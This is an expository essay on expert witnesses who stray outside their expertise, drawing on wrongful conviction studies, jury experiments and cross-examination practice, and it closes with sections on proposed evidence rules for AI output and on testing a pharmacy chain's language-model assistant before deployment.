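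Objecting before the expert answers works only when the question shows what is coming. In the Florida car accident case, the engineer Calum McRae went from describing the forces on a spine to discussing the plaintiff's injuries in one answer. If the firearms examiner has already said "yes", the defence can ask the judge to strike the answer. It stays in the transcript but no longer counts as evidence, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. A judge may instead let the opinion stand and tell the jurors to give it little weight or to use it only for a particular purpose.

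The last resort is a mistrial. If the judge thinks no instruction can repair the damage, the trial stops. The case may start again with a new jury, in which case witnesses have to return and a defendant in custody may wait months longer. Judges avoid this when they can, so once jurors have heard a bad opinion, a fair trial usually depends on their obeying an instruction to ignore it. *Shafia* calls that instruction the general remedy.

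### Can jurors ignore what an expert has told them?

Several people at Goudge's inquiry doubted it. The law professor Erica Beecher-Monas compared it to "unringing the bell", and the forensic scientist Katherine Gruspier thought giving such opinions limited weight, as in *Marquard*, didn't seem to work.

Experiments give a good deal of support to lawyers who hesitate to object. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. In a typical study, people playing jurors read about a trial, and some versions include a damaging piece of inadmissible evidence, with or without an instruction to disregard it. Across the studies, such evidence moved verdicts toward the side it supported, and an instruction did not necessarily remove the effect. When a lawyer objected and the judge let the evidence in, it seemed to affect verdicts more, presumably because the argument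 had drawn attention to it.

The instruction did seem to work better when the judge gave a reason, though which reason probably matters. In an experiment that Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers published in 1997, mock jurors in a murder case learned of an incriminating recording that the judge then excluded. They largely ignored it if the judge said it was too hard to hear, but not if the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. This seems sensible for people who want to reach the right verdict, since an illegal recording can still be accurate.

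It is also fairly good news for cases where experts stray, since courts exclude such opinions because they may well be wrong. Telling jurors "This witness has never been trained to find out why someone died" explains why the answer is worth little, whereas "Disregard that answer" sounds like a technicality.

The timing of a correction may matter too. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies, with 6,527 participants, of how people respond when false information is corrected. Corrections did not completely remove the influence of the false information. They worked less well when it had come from a credible source or when the correction came late, and better when the original source made the correction. These were not studies of trials, but an expert witness is almost by definition a credible source, and judges often leave their main instructions until the end of a trial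 that may have lasted weeks. On this evidence, LeSage's immediate interruption looks better than waiting until then. It might be better still to make the expert tell the jury that he or she is not qualified to give the opinion.

Many of these studies used confessions, criminal records or recordings rather than opinions from experts testifying outside their field. Many participants also decided alone, without a discussion in which another juror might remind them of the instruction. The results therefore don't show how often a struck opinion changes a verdict.

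The problem remains when a judge sits without a jury. The Supreme Court said in *Sekhon* that trial judges are used to putting inadmissible evidence out of their minds. But in 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski reported experiments in which inadmissible information sometimes influenced American judges deciding hypothetical cases. For example, the judges were able to ignore a confession that police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer, but were influenced by a privileged conversation between a client and a lawyer.

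### Scripts and transcripts

An organisation that employs experts can also tell them in advance what not to say, and check afterwards whether they said it. The US Justice Department began doing this for its own forensic examiners in 2018, while the FBI was still dealing with the results of a review of its old testimony about hair. Each discipline has a Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports, a document that lists the conclusions examiners may state and the claims they must avoid. Firearms examiners may say that a cartridge case came from a particular gun, but not that they have excluded every other gun in the world, that their method never fails, or that the number of examinations they have done proves their accuracy.

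A list is easier to follow than a general duty to stay within one's expertise, because the examiner can check a planned sentence against it. But the lists mostly deal with exaggeration within a discipline, and would have done little to stop Smith's profile of people who shake babies. They don't bind state or local laboratories, which handle most American criminal cases, and a defendant can't enforce them in court.

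Careful wording may also affect jurors less than intended. Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier (2020) gave mock jurors a criminal case with different versions of a firearms examiner's conclusion, with about 200 people for each version. Guilty verdicts did not measurably change when the examiner declared a match in the softer terms that government bodies or judges had proposed. They fell only when the examiner made the much weaker statement that the defendant's gun could not be excluded. Jurors apparently took the other versions to mean that it was his gun.

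The Justice Department also announced that its laboratories would monitor testimony by watching examiners in court or reading transcripts. Someone who knows the discipline can then check each answer without trying to win the case or having to decide in seconds whether to object. That would help with errors like Smith's account of Sharon's wounds, which a judge had little chance of recognising. However, the jury may already have convicted by the time the error is found. Monitoring protects later defendants, but it helps the defendant in that case only if the laboratory tells the lawyers what it found.

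In Ontario, Justice Patrick Dunn criticised Smith's evidence in detail as early as 1991, when he acquitted a girl accused of shaking a baby to death while babysitting. Smith became head of the forensic unit the following year and kept testifying for about a decade. Goudge recommended that the attorney general find a way to pass judges' criticisms on to the people who supervise forensic pathologists. *From Schadenfreude to Contemplation* points out that it was unclear how such comments would be reported and to whom, and whether opposing lawyers in later trials would have access to them.

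## Does cross-examination expose an expert who has left the field?

An opinion outside an expert's field can reach the jury because nobody objects or because the judge allows it. The opposing lawyer can still question the expert about it, and American courts rely heavily on this questioning. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named "vigorous cross-examination" among the proper ways to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible". Cross-examination can fail because the lawyer doesn't get the expert to reveal the problem, or because the jurors don't then give the opinion less weight.

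### Questions that find the edge of a field

Cross-examiners may ask leading questions, which suggest the answer and give the witness little chance to elaborate. When an expert's field is in doubt, a lawyer often starts by trying to narrow the experience listed on the CV. For example, the lawyer may show the jury that a witness with twenty years in a forensic laboratory spent all of them on firearms. The lawyer then goes through the reasoning one step at a time, asking what supports each step and who did the work. In American federal courts, the lawyer can require the expert to disclose the underlying facts and data, and can read out passages from a textbook or article that the court accepts as reliable. The lawyer can also use the expert's earlier statements, such as a cautious written report or testimony in another case that took the opposite view.

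Suppose nobody objects in the kitchen shooting case, and the firearms examiner tells the jury that residue on the accused's sleeve shows that he fired the pistol. The defence lawyer asks how many residue samples the examiner has analysed. He says he has analysed none himself and that another section does that. She asks whether he wrote the residue report, and he says he only read it. "Could someone standing beside the gun get residue on his sleeve?" He supposes so. "Or someone who picked it up afterwards?" He says that is possible. "How did you rule those out?" He says he would have to ask his colleague.

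A residue specialist would have been ready for the last three questions. The lawyer could risk the final one, which isn't leading, because she had already asked a specialist and knew there was no good answer. She would be wise to stop there, because if she asked whether the witness's opinion was therefore worthless, he could reply with a speech about his long experience.

In *My Cousin Vinny*, the prosecutor tests Miss Vito, the disputed car expert, with a trick question. He asks for the correct ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a particular engine, and she answers that nobody could say, because Chevrolet didn't make that engine in 1955. A bluffer would probably have offered a number, much as people in the overclaiming experiments claimed to recognise invented terms. But the question is risky for the lawyer, because a real specialist who spots the false premise looks more credible,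 as Miss Vito does.

An ordinary question can also backfire. Roy Meadow made his Grand National comparison when the defence was questioning his figure of 1 in 73 million, and the comparison made the figure more memorable.

### Trials that convicted innocent people

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, looked for the trial transcripts of 156 people who were convicted after prosecutors called forensic analysts, and whom DNA tests later cleared. They found 137 transcripts. In 82 of those trials (60%), a prosecution analyst drew a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data to support it. The 72 analysts responsible came from 25 states, so the problem wasn't confined to a few individuals.

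A jury convicted Gary Dotson, one of the cleared men, of rape in 1979. An analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. But the victim was also type B, and her own fluids in the sample could have produced the whole result, so any man could have been the source. The method was sound and the analyst knew how to use it. A lawyer who thought to ask for the victim's blood type could have exposed the error in two or three questions.

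Defence lawyers in these trials rarely asked such questions. They called their own experts in only 19 of the 137 cases, partly because courts often refused to pay for them. Garrett and Neufeld found no invalid testimony from these experts, who often pointed out the prosecution analysts' mistakes.

The sample can't show how often cross-examination works. Every trial in it ended with the conviction of an innocent person, so it excludes any case in which a lawyer discredited a bad analyst and won an acquittal. Most of the cases were also rapes from the 1980s. But the transcripts do show that in dozens of very serious trials, hardly anyone tried to use cross-examination to challenge the testimony that most needed challenging.

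Most of the analysts exaggerated within their own discipline, but some also testified outside it. Joyce Gilchrist, a forensic analyst in Oklahoma, agreed at Curtis McCarty's murder trial that he had been physically present during the violence against the victim. A defence expert corrected her blood-group statistics, and Gilchrist admitted that she was not qualified to give her opinion about McCarty's presence. The jury convicted him anyway, and he received a death sentence. An appeal court reversed the conviction in 1988, calling it "inconceivable" that she had given such an opinion. A second jury convicted him the following year, and he remained in prison until 2007.

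The FBI later reviewed its own examiners' testimony about hair. Before DNA testing of hair became routine, examiners compared hairs under a microscope. They could say that a hair might have come from a certain person, but not how many other people it might have come from, because nobody knew how common the features were. According to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement by the FBI, the Justice Department and two defence organisations, examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials (96%) where they gave evidence against the defendant. Thirty-five of those defendants received death sentences, and examiners had made errors in 33 of their cases.

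Reviewers counted three kinds of error: attributing a hair to one person and nobody else, putting odds on a match, and citing the number of hairs an examiner had compared as proof of accuracy. A hair examiner who puts odds on a match is testifying about statistics, and at least one made Meadow's mistake. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1990 trial of Glenn Payne in California. The examiner, Mark Moriyama, gave odds of 1 in 2,700 for one hair and 1 in 48 for another, then multiplied them to get 1 in 129,600. Neither figure had a sound basis, and to multiply them he had to assume that the two matches were independent. He repudiated this testimony almost twenty years later.

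The 96% figure is less reliable than it looks. Kaye (2015), in *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science* (the title refers to giving opinions beyond one's knowledge), doubted whether the review's early figures were a valid measure of exaggeration and called for the FBI to release the material so that others could check. The FBI has not published the transcripts or the names of the cases. Kaye also pointed out that the review concerned what examiners said about a match, and that a match can still be weak evidence.

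By 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 93% of 484 transcripts but only 50% of 1,729 written reports. The comparison is imperfect because the reports were short, followed templates and mostly came from cases without an available transcript. Still, Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial, and that hostile questioning may have contributed. Ontario's inquiry into Charles Smith had also found that experts strayed more when speaking than when writing. Cross-examiners can use this difference by asking "Where does your report say that?", a question that is easy to prepare.

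Many defence lawyers got hair examiners to admit the limits of hair comparison. At Dale Brison's 1991 trial for sexual assault, the examiner agreed under cross-examination that hair comparison was subjective, that it was far less exact than fingerprint comparison, and that other people's hair could look the same. On re-direct examination, a last round of questions from the side that called the witness, the prosecutor asked whether she was confident that the hair was similar to and consistent with Brison's. She said she was, and the jury convicted Brison, who was innocent.

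Drew Whitley's lawyer had a better opportunity in 1989. Dorothy Menges had examined hair fragments from a stocking that a murderer had worn as a mask. She said they were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's hair, but almost immediately used that word anyway. The lawyer pressed her, and the judge joined in, asking repeatedly whether the hairs were consistent until she said yes. When asked whether she could limit the number of people they might have come from, she replied that they came from one individual. She may only have meant that all the fragments came from the same head.

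The cross-examination of Menges was competent, but it left her evidence sounding stronger than before. In his closing speech, the prosecutor claimed she had said, "I have no doubt those hairs came from Drew Whitley," when she had said she couldn't tell whose they were. The defence lawyer asked for a mistrial. The judge instead told the jurors what he remembered her saying, but added that they should rely on their own memory if it differed.

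Cole and colleagues draw a discouraging conclusion from such cases. Unlike the FBI's examiners, state and local examiners had mostly used language that the FBI would call appropriate. In 61% of the wrongful convictions they contributed to, they said only something like "similar" or "consistent with". Careful wording didn't save these defendants, so forcing an examiner to use it under cross-examination may not help much. But here too the data include no acquittals, and cautious testimony may have saved other defendants.

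### Do jurors use what the questions reveal?

Researchers can include the missing acquittals by running the same trial many times with mock jurors and changing one thing. These experiments can show whether cross-examination makes jurors more discerning or just more sceptical. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of jurors believe an expert whether the evidence is sound or flawed. If cross-examination lowers belief to 40% in both cases, jurors have become more sceptical. If it lowers belief only in the flawed evidence, to 30%, they have become more discerning, which is what courts want.

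In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether PCBs, the chemicals in *Joiner*, had caused a plaintiff's illness. They varied how strong one expert's credentials were and how technical his language was. Strong credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was hard to follow. When he spoke plainly, jurors relied mostly on what he said. So jurors may rely most on an expert's credentials when they are least able to notice that the question is outside his field. A lawyer may help them just by getting the expert to explain a step in ordinary words.

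Flaws in a study are hard to explain through cross-examination. Margaret Bull Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Kellye Hebert (1999) showed people a simulated sexual harassment trial in which a psychologist described a study. Among other things, the researchers varied whether the study measured what it was supposed to measure. Participants did not properly take this into account, even when the cross-examiner asked scientifically informed questions.

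Jacqueline Austin and Kovera had more success in 2015 with a simpler flaw, a missing control group. If half the people who take a remedy recover, that means little unless we know how many recover without it. When the cross-examiner pointed this out, mock jurors were better at telling the flawed study from the sound one. McAuliff and Duckworth found in 2010 that people can sometimes notice a missing control group unaided, so the cross-examiner was building on an idea jurors could already partly understand.

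Four years later the same two researchers tested subtler flaws (Austin was by then publishing as Chorn). Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises the experiment. A psychologist testified about an intelligence test. In some versions the test was less reliable, meaning it gave less consistent results. In others she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes, so she knew what result to expect, and she admitted under cross-examination that this could have made the test invalid. These admissions did not help the 192 mock jurors judge the quality of the evidence. The researchers divided the jurors among several versions of the trial, so they could have missed a modest effect, though the admission was about as clear as a lawyer could hope to get.

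Yet similar admissions mattered in a criminal case. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) tested jurors' reactions to a prosecution dentist who compared bite marks. Jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict when he admitted that his interpretation was subjective, or that he had seen irrelevant information that could have biased him. Experts could protect themselves by arranging not to see such information. Jurors probably find it easier to imagine a dentist seeing the match that the police expect than to imagine a psychologist's expectations changing a child's test score.

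The most encouraging results come from telling jurors how often the expert is wrong. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (2020), ran two experiments, each with about 1,400 people who read a trial transcript that included a forensic examiner's testimony. Some versions gave the examiner's results on blind proficiency tests, the kind hidden in ordinary casework that PCAST wanted. Poor results made examiners less persuasive, but good results did not produce more convictions than no results, apparently because jurors had assumed that an examiner they knew nothing about was good. In the second experiment, cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had scored poorly. High scores gave examiners some protection from it, according to Duke Center for Science and Justice's *New CSAFE Study Shows Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence*.

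That pattern looks like discernment, perhaps because the information was easier to use than in the failed experiments. A juror doesn't need to know anything about fingerprints to understand that an examiner often makes mistakes. To use the information about the intelligence test, a juror had to understand how an expectation can affect a score and then work out how much that mattered in this case.

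None of these experiments had an expert testify outside their field. Their results suggest that pointing out "You are not a statistician" should work fairly well, because it is as simple as a test score. But the jurors who convicted Curtis Weeks, the prisoner with HIV, knew that one of the experts against him was a psychologist. Jurors probably give less weight to a gap in an expert's training than to a record of mistakes, because they can assume that a clever professional has filled the gap.

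### The rival expert

A defence expert can say directly what a lawyer has to get a hostile witness to admit, and jurors may take it more seriously from someone with credentials. In one experiment, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case with invalid hair testimony. A defence expert who explained its limits led to more not-guilty verdicts, while a judge's instructions about them had no effect. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett reported in *Battling to a Draw* (2021) that a defence expert could also neutralise prosecution fingerprint evidence.

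Lora Levett and Kovera had reached a much less hopeful conclusion in 2008. They gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who discussed the defence expert's methods, or one who did not discuss them. Hearing a second expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at telling sound research from flawed. They convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, even if the defence expert's research was sound and the prosecution's expert did not discuss it.

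These findings can be reconciled. The hair experiment included only invalid testimony, so it couldn't show whether a defence expert would have damaged valid testimony just as much. Levett and Kovera included both. General scepticism helped the defendant in the hair experiment because the bad expert was the prosecution's, but it hurt the defendant in Levett and Kovera's study because it discredited his own expert.

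A rival expert may therefore help most before the trial, by telling the lawyer what to ask, which lawyers often need. When Chorn and Kovera gave 95 lawyers a description of the intelligence test, their ratings reflected how reliable it was but not whether the psychologist had expected a particular result. In an earlier study that Palo Alto University also mentions, 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude an opposing expert however good the research was, but an objection made to every expert doesn't help a judge decide which ones to exclude.

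Even a well-advised lawyer needs the data. Dotson's lawyer needed the victim's blood type, and a lawyer who wants to use an examiner's proficiency results needs the laboratory to run blind tests and disclose the results. English experts must disclose poor results, but a laboratory that sets only easy tests will have few poor results to disclose.

Civil litigants with money often have all of this before the trial starts, and cross-examination seems to work better for them. The damages expert in the *Mountaineers* dispute conceded at his deposition that he was not an expert on surveys, and the hydrogeologist in *Dura* admitted that he was not an expert in groundwater models. In both cases a judge learned of the problem in time and excluded the opinions. Gilchrist also admitted that she was not qualified to give one of her opinions, but the jury at McCarty's trial had already heard it. A concession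 about an expert's field is probably more useful to a judge who can exclude the opinion than to jurors who have already heard it, even though judges do not reliably spot scientific flaws.

### Questioning experts together

In an ordinary trial, an expert may testify days before the expert on the other side, and each answers only the lawyers' questions. Australian courts and tribunals developed an alternative called concurrent evidence, or less formally "hot-tubbing". It typically works like this:

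1. The experts exchange reports, then meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about, with reasons.
2. They take the oath together and sit side by side, often after the witnesses of fact have finished.
3. The judge takes them through the disagreements one by one. Each expert explains a position, and the others may comment and ask questions.
4. The lawyers then ask their own questions.

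In *The Effectiveness of Expert Evidence*, a paper for Australian barristers, Livesey (2017) lists concurrent evidence, in which experts testify together, among the remedies for experts who try to please whoever pays them. It might also help when experts stray outside their field. A lawyer may not realise that an answer has moved into another subject, but a specialist in that subject usually will, and can say so before the judge moves on. Experts may also be less willing to bluff beside someone who knows the literature.

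Assessments of concurrent evidence, in which experts testify together, rely mainly on the views of people who have used it. In a 2005 evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, tribunal members mostly said that it made competing opinions easier to compare. Hazel Genn's 2012 interim report on a pilot in Manchester was also favourable, though it covered only a few cases. English civil courts have formally been able to use the procedure since 2013. But judges can find a discussion clearer without reaching more accurate decisions, and they rarely learn afterwards which expert was right. A fluent expert may also dominate a hesitant one. Edmond and San Roque, two Australian legal scholars, see limits both in traditional safeguards such as cross-examination and in newer attempts to manage forensic evidence in criminal trials.

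Experts may feel pressed to agree at the meeting before the hearing, as the psychologist in *Jones v Kaney* said she had. Courts also use concurrent evidence mostly in civil cases without a jury, so it has done little to help defendants like Brison and Whitley.

The choice of participants matters most for exposing an expert who is outside the field. The English rules provide for questioning experts from similar disciplines together, which makes sense if they disagree about a diagnosis. But two paediatricians could wrongly agree that the risk of two cot deaths is the risk of one multiplied by itself. To guard against this, the judge would have to check before the discussion starts that at least one participant is qualified to answer each disputed question.

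## Can an AI system be qualified for a subject before it answers questions in it?

Courts try to decide whether an expert is competent before anyone relies on the expert's opinion, because a correction afterwards often comes too late. An overseer could try to do the same with a language model by testing it on a subject before letting it answer the public's questions about that subject. The nearest attempt to apply expert gatekeeping to machines is proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which concerns AI output offered as evidence at trial.

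### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose the police run a photograph through a facial recognition program, which matches it to a suspect. If an expert relies on the match, Rule 702 applies, and the judge must consider whether the program is reliable. Judges already do this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, mentions an engineer who had used ChatGPT to confirm his finding that a splitting maul was defective. The court let him testify because the finding came from decades of experience and his own analysis. But the prosecution might instead call an officer who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover that officer, so a witness who knows less than the expert could face an easier test.

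The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a proposed rule that would close this gap, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. "Machine-generated evidence" would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements whenever it would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Furman reported that, of the 59 comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

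Many opponents thought the rule unnecessary. The Justice Department said judges could already demand an expert and nobody had yet shown the problem arising in court. One person searched for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none, according to testimony submitted for a January 2026 hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

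Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence. One of them, Nicole Owens, told the committee that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents does an expert's work. The two sides may both be right about the facts, because a search of decided cases finds only evidence that somebody challenged and a judge ruled on, and most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea.

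Others feared that the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and a group of defence lawyers wanted a presumption that AI opinions be admitted only through an expert. The committee's reporter, the professor who prepares its drafts, called this fear a common misconception because a gap in the current rules makes AI output easier to admit than a comparable human opinion. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* gives a similar reason for the College's support of the rule, which is that AI output often functions like expert testimony and so should meet the same standard.

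The draft changed in response to criticism. The May 2026 version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine generates, and it requires advance notice to the other side. It also requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee preferred this version to two stricter ones but decided to consult specialists at a meeting set for 15 October 2026 in Boston before publishing it again. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, from the same defence lawyers' group, LCJ, urged participants to discuss whether anyone could properly challenge such evidence at trial without an expert there to answer questions.

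The rule now looks unlikely to go ahead soon. Around the time of the Boston meeting, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The notices summarised in PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) suggest that it is not among the federal rule changes out for comment in 2026. As early as May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

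Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would instead fill the gap by extending the rule against hearsay, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). A witness generally can't testify that a neighbour said the defendant did it, and under Bellin's proposal a witness generally couldn't testify that ChatGPT said so either. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement.

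Ontario is closer to adopting its own rule. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft civil rules under which a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. The drafters had sent the rules to the province's attorney general and expected a revised text in November 2026.

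### What a judge would check

Rule 707 may never take effect, but the committee's draft note on applying it is still useful. The note lists what a judge would need to know about a system before relying on it, and most of the list also applies outside a trial.

A judge would first consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, because a program trained mostly on adult faces may do badly with teenagers. The judge would then look for evidence that someone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, much as the Supreme Court in *Kumho Tire* asked whether the expert could diagnose that particular tyre. Good results on passport photographs are little evidence of how a system will do on a blurred picture from a shop's security camera.

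The judge would next consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on the rule, wanted parties to identify the exact version of the model and the conditions in which it ran. This is important for language models, which may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The judge would also consider whether anyone other than the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators could access it, for instance through a research licence.

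The note also warns about "function creep", the use of a system for purposes that nobody intended. This is easy to recognise when a program has one specific purpose. For example, if a shop bought face-matching software to unlock its staff entrance and the police then used it to identify a robber, that would be function creep. A general-purpose language model has no comparably specific purpose, and its developer may advertise it as useful for almost anything. Somebody has to write down a purpose for such a model before anyone can say that a use falls outside it.

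The draft note says that a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain its results, but that validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome the problem. An explanation can expose flaws that testing misses. In one example from the committee's papers, researchers discovered that a system that had learned to pick out photographs of horses was responding to a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. Another system told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Both would have passed a test made of similar photographs. But nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, so a judge who insisted on a full explanation would exclude every such model, however accurate.

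So an AI system's qualification has to depend mostly on testing. The horse example shows that the test questions must differ from the training material in the ways that real questions will.

### A file for the pharmacy's assistant

An organisation that deploys a model could keep the answers to these questions in a qualification file, a document that plays the part of the expert's CV, report and proficiency results. For the pharmacy chain's assistant, which staff had tested on adult doses but not on doses for infants, the file might look like this, with invented details:

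| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Questions covered | Doses of non-prescription medicines for healthy adults |
| Questions not covered | Children, pregnancy, suspected overdose, combinations with prescription medicines |
| Use | Customers type questions at home and may act on the answer without speaking to a pharmacist |
| System | Model version, the company's instructions to it, and the medicines database with its date |
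| Test | 600 questions drawn at random from what customers really asked, with answers that two pharmacists had agreed beforehand |
| Results | Mistakes in each group of questions, how dangerous each one was, and how high the true error rate could be |
| Testers | People who neither built the assistant nor answer to those who did |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, the instructions or the database |

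Companies would be most tempted to leave out the second row, but it is important because an overseer can compare a customer's question with an explicit exclusion much more easily than with a general description such as "medicines". The exclusions in the Dutch register of forensic experts have the same advantage.

The test should use customers' own words because wording affects answers. Justice Peter Lauwers, who leads the Ontario project, expects that asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues will produce materially different results from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. A pharmacist writing test questions will probably ask "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?", whereas a customer with toothache writes "ok to take 2 more if the last ones didnt work". The assistant will get questions like the customer's,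 which is leading and omits the time of the last dose.

People can also use a file like this to criticise the company later. If the assistant gives a harmful answer about a pregnant customer, the file shows whether the company had tested such questions, excluded them but failed to block them, or never thought about them.

### How many questions are enough?

The committee's papers quote a question from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Which would you trust, an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has made 100 safe flights but comes with no guaranteed explanation? Most people would choose the second, though 100 safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of a crash on each flight is *p*, the chance of 100 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5%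 when *p* is 3%. The record therefore can't exclude, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a crash rate of roughly one flight in 33.

The rule of 3/*n*, which also limits what a forensic examiner's perfect score can prove, comes from the same reasoning. After *n* correct answers and no mistakes, the highest error rate still compatible with the result is the one that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The pharmacy's assistant therefore needs 300 correct answers out of 300 before the company can write "under 1%" in the file. One mistake raises the limit to about 1.6%. The company would need to ask about 475 questions to claim "under 1%" despite one mistake.

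This assumes that the questions are independent and fairly represent what customers ask. If staff write 30 questions and reword each of them ten times, they may learn little more from the resulting 300 than from the original 30, and the limit is then closer to 10%. The company also has to set the number of questions in advance and use them only once. If staff see the mistakes, adjust the assistant's instructions and run the same 300 questions again, a perfect score mostly shows that they fixed those mistakes.

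Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how harmful the mistakes are. At that rate, an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month gives 1,000 wrong answers. If the assistant is only telling people to take a tablet with food when it makes no difference, the company can accept those mistakes. But even a few answers in which it tells someone to double a dose of paracetamol would be unacceptable, so the company needs a separate and much lower limit for dangerous mistakes. Showing that these happen less than once in 10,000 answers would take about 30,000 test questions without one.

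An assistant can also score well overall and still do badly on one subject. Suppose the company tests it more broadly, on 1,000 questions, and it gets 950 right. Forty of the 1,000 questions are about infants, and it gets only 24 of those right. Its accuracy is 60% on infants and 96.5% on everything else, but a report that gives only the overall score of 95% leaves this difference out. Overall accuracy also depends on how often users ask about each subject. If one question in five is about infants, overall accuracy falls to about 89%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

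With only 40 questions, the assistant's true accuracy on infants could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Even 74% is far too low for medicine, so the company already knows enough to exclude infants. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If the 1,000 questions fall into 25 groups of 40, and the assistant is equally good at all of them, there is still about a 30% chance that at least one group will score 34 out of 40 or worse by bad luck. A sensible company would retest a low-scoring group with new questions and keep it out of the assistant's scope in the meantime.

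Like American judges assessing experts' fields, people qualifying an AI system cannot test every possible question separately, so they have to decide how finely to divide a subject. The Florida court that ordered a new trial over an engineer's opinion on a spinal injury looked at what the answer depended on. A pharmacist can group questions about doses in a similar way. An infant's dose depends on weight and on organs that are still developing, while an adult's mostly does not, so infants need a separate group. Different brands of the same tablet probably do not need separate groups.

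A language model is much easier to test than a human witness. No court could ask a firearms examiner to make 6,000 comparisons before testifying, but a model can answer 6,000 questions in an afternoon. The main expense is paying pharmacists to agree on the right answers and mark the results. At five minutes a question, that would take 500 hours, a serious cost for one shop but a small one for a national chain.

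### When a good score misleads

Developers and customers often rely on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Some have poor answer keys. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, then perhaps the most widely quoted benchmark, which covers 57 subjects from law to virology. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error. In the virology questions they checked, the figure was 57%, so a model could score badly in that subject by answering correctly. With that many errors, a benchmark also can't be used to distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, which is the range that matters for advice about medicines.

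An AI system can do well on a sound test and still do badly when people use it. In a randomised study that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026, about 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Participants often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at asking for missing details. But the study is a clear example of validation in the wrong circumstances, because the 95% figure measured how the models handled complete,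 well-organised case descriptions, which members of the public are unlikely to type in.

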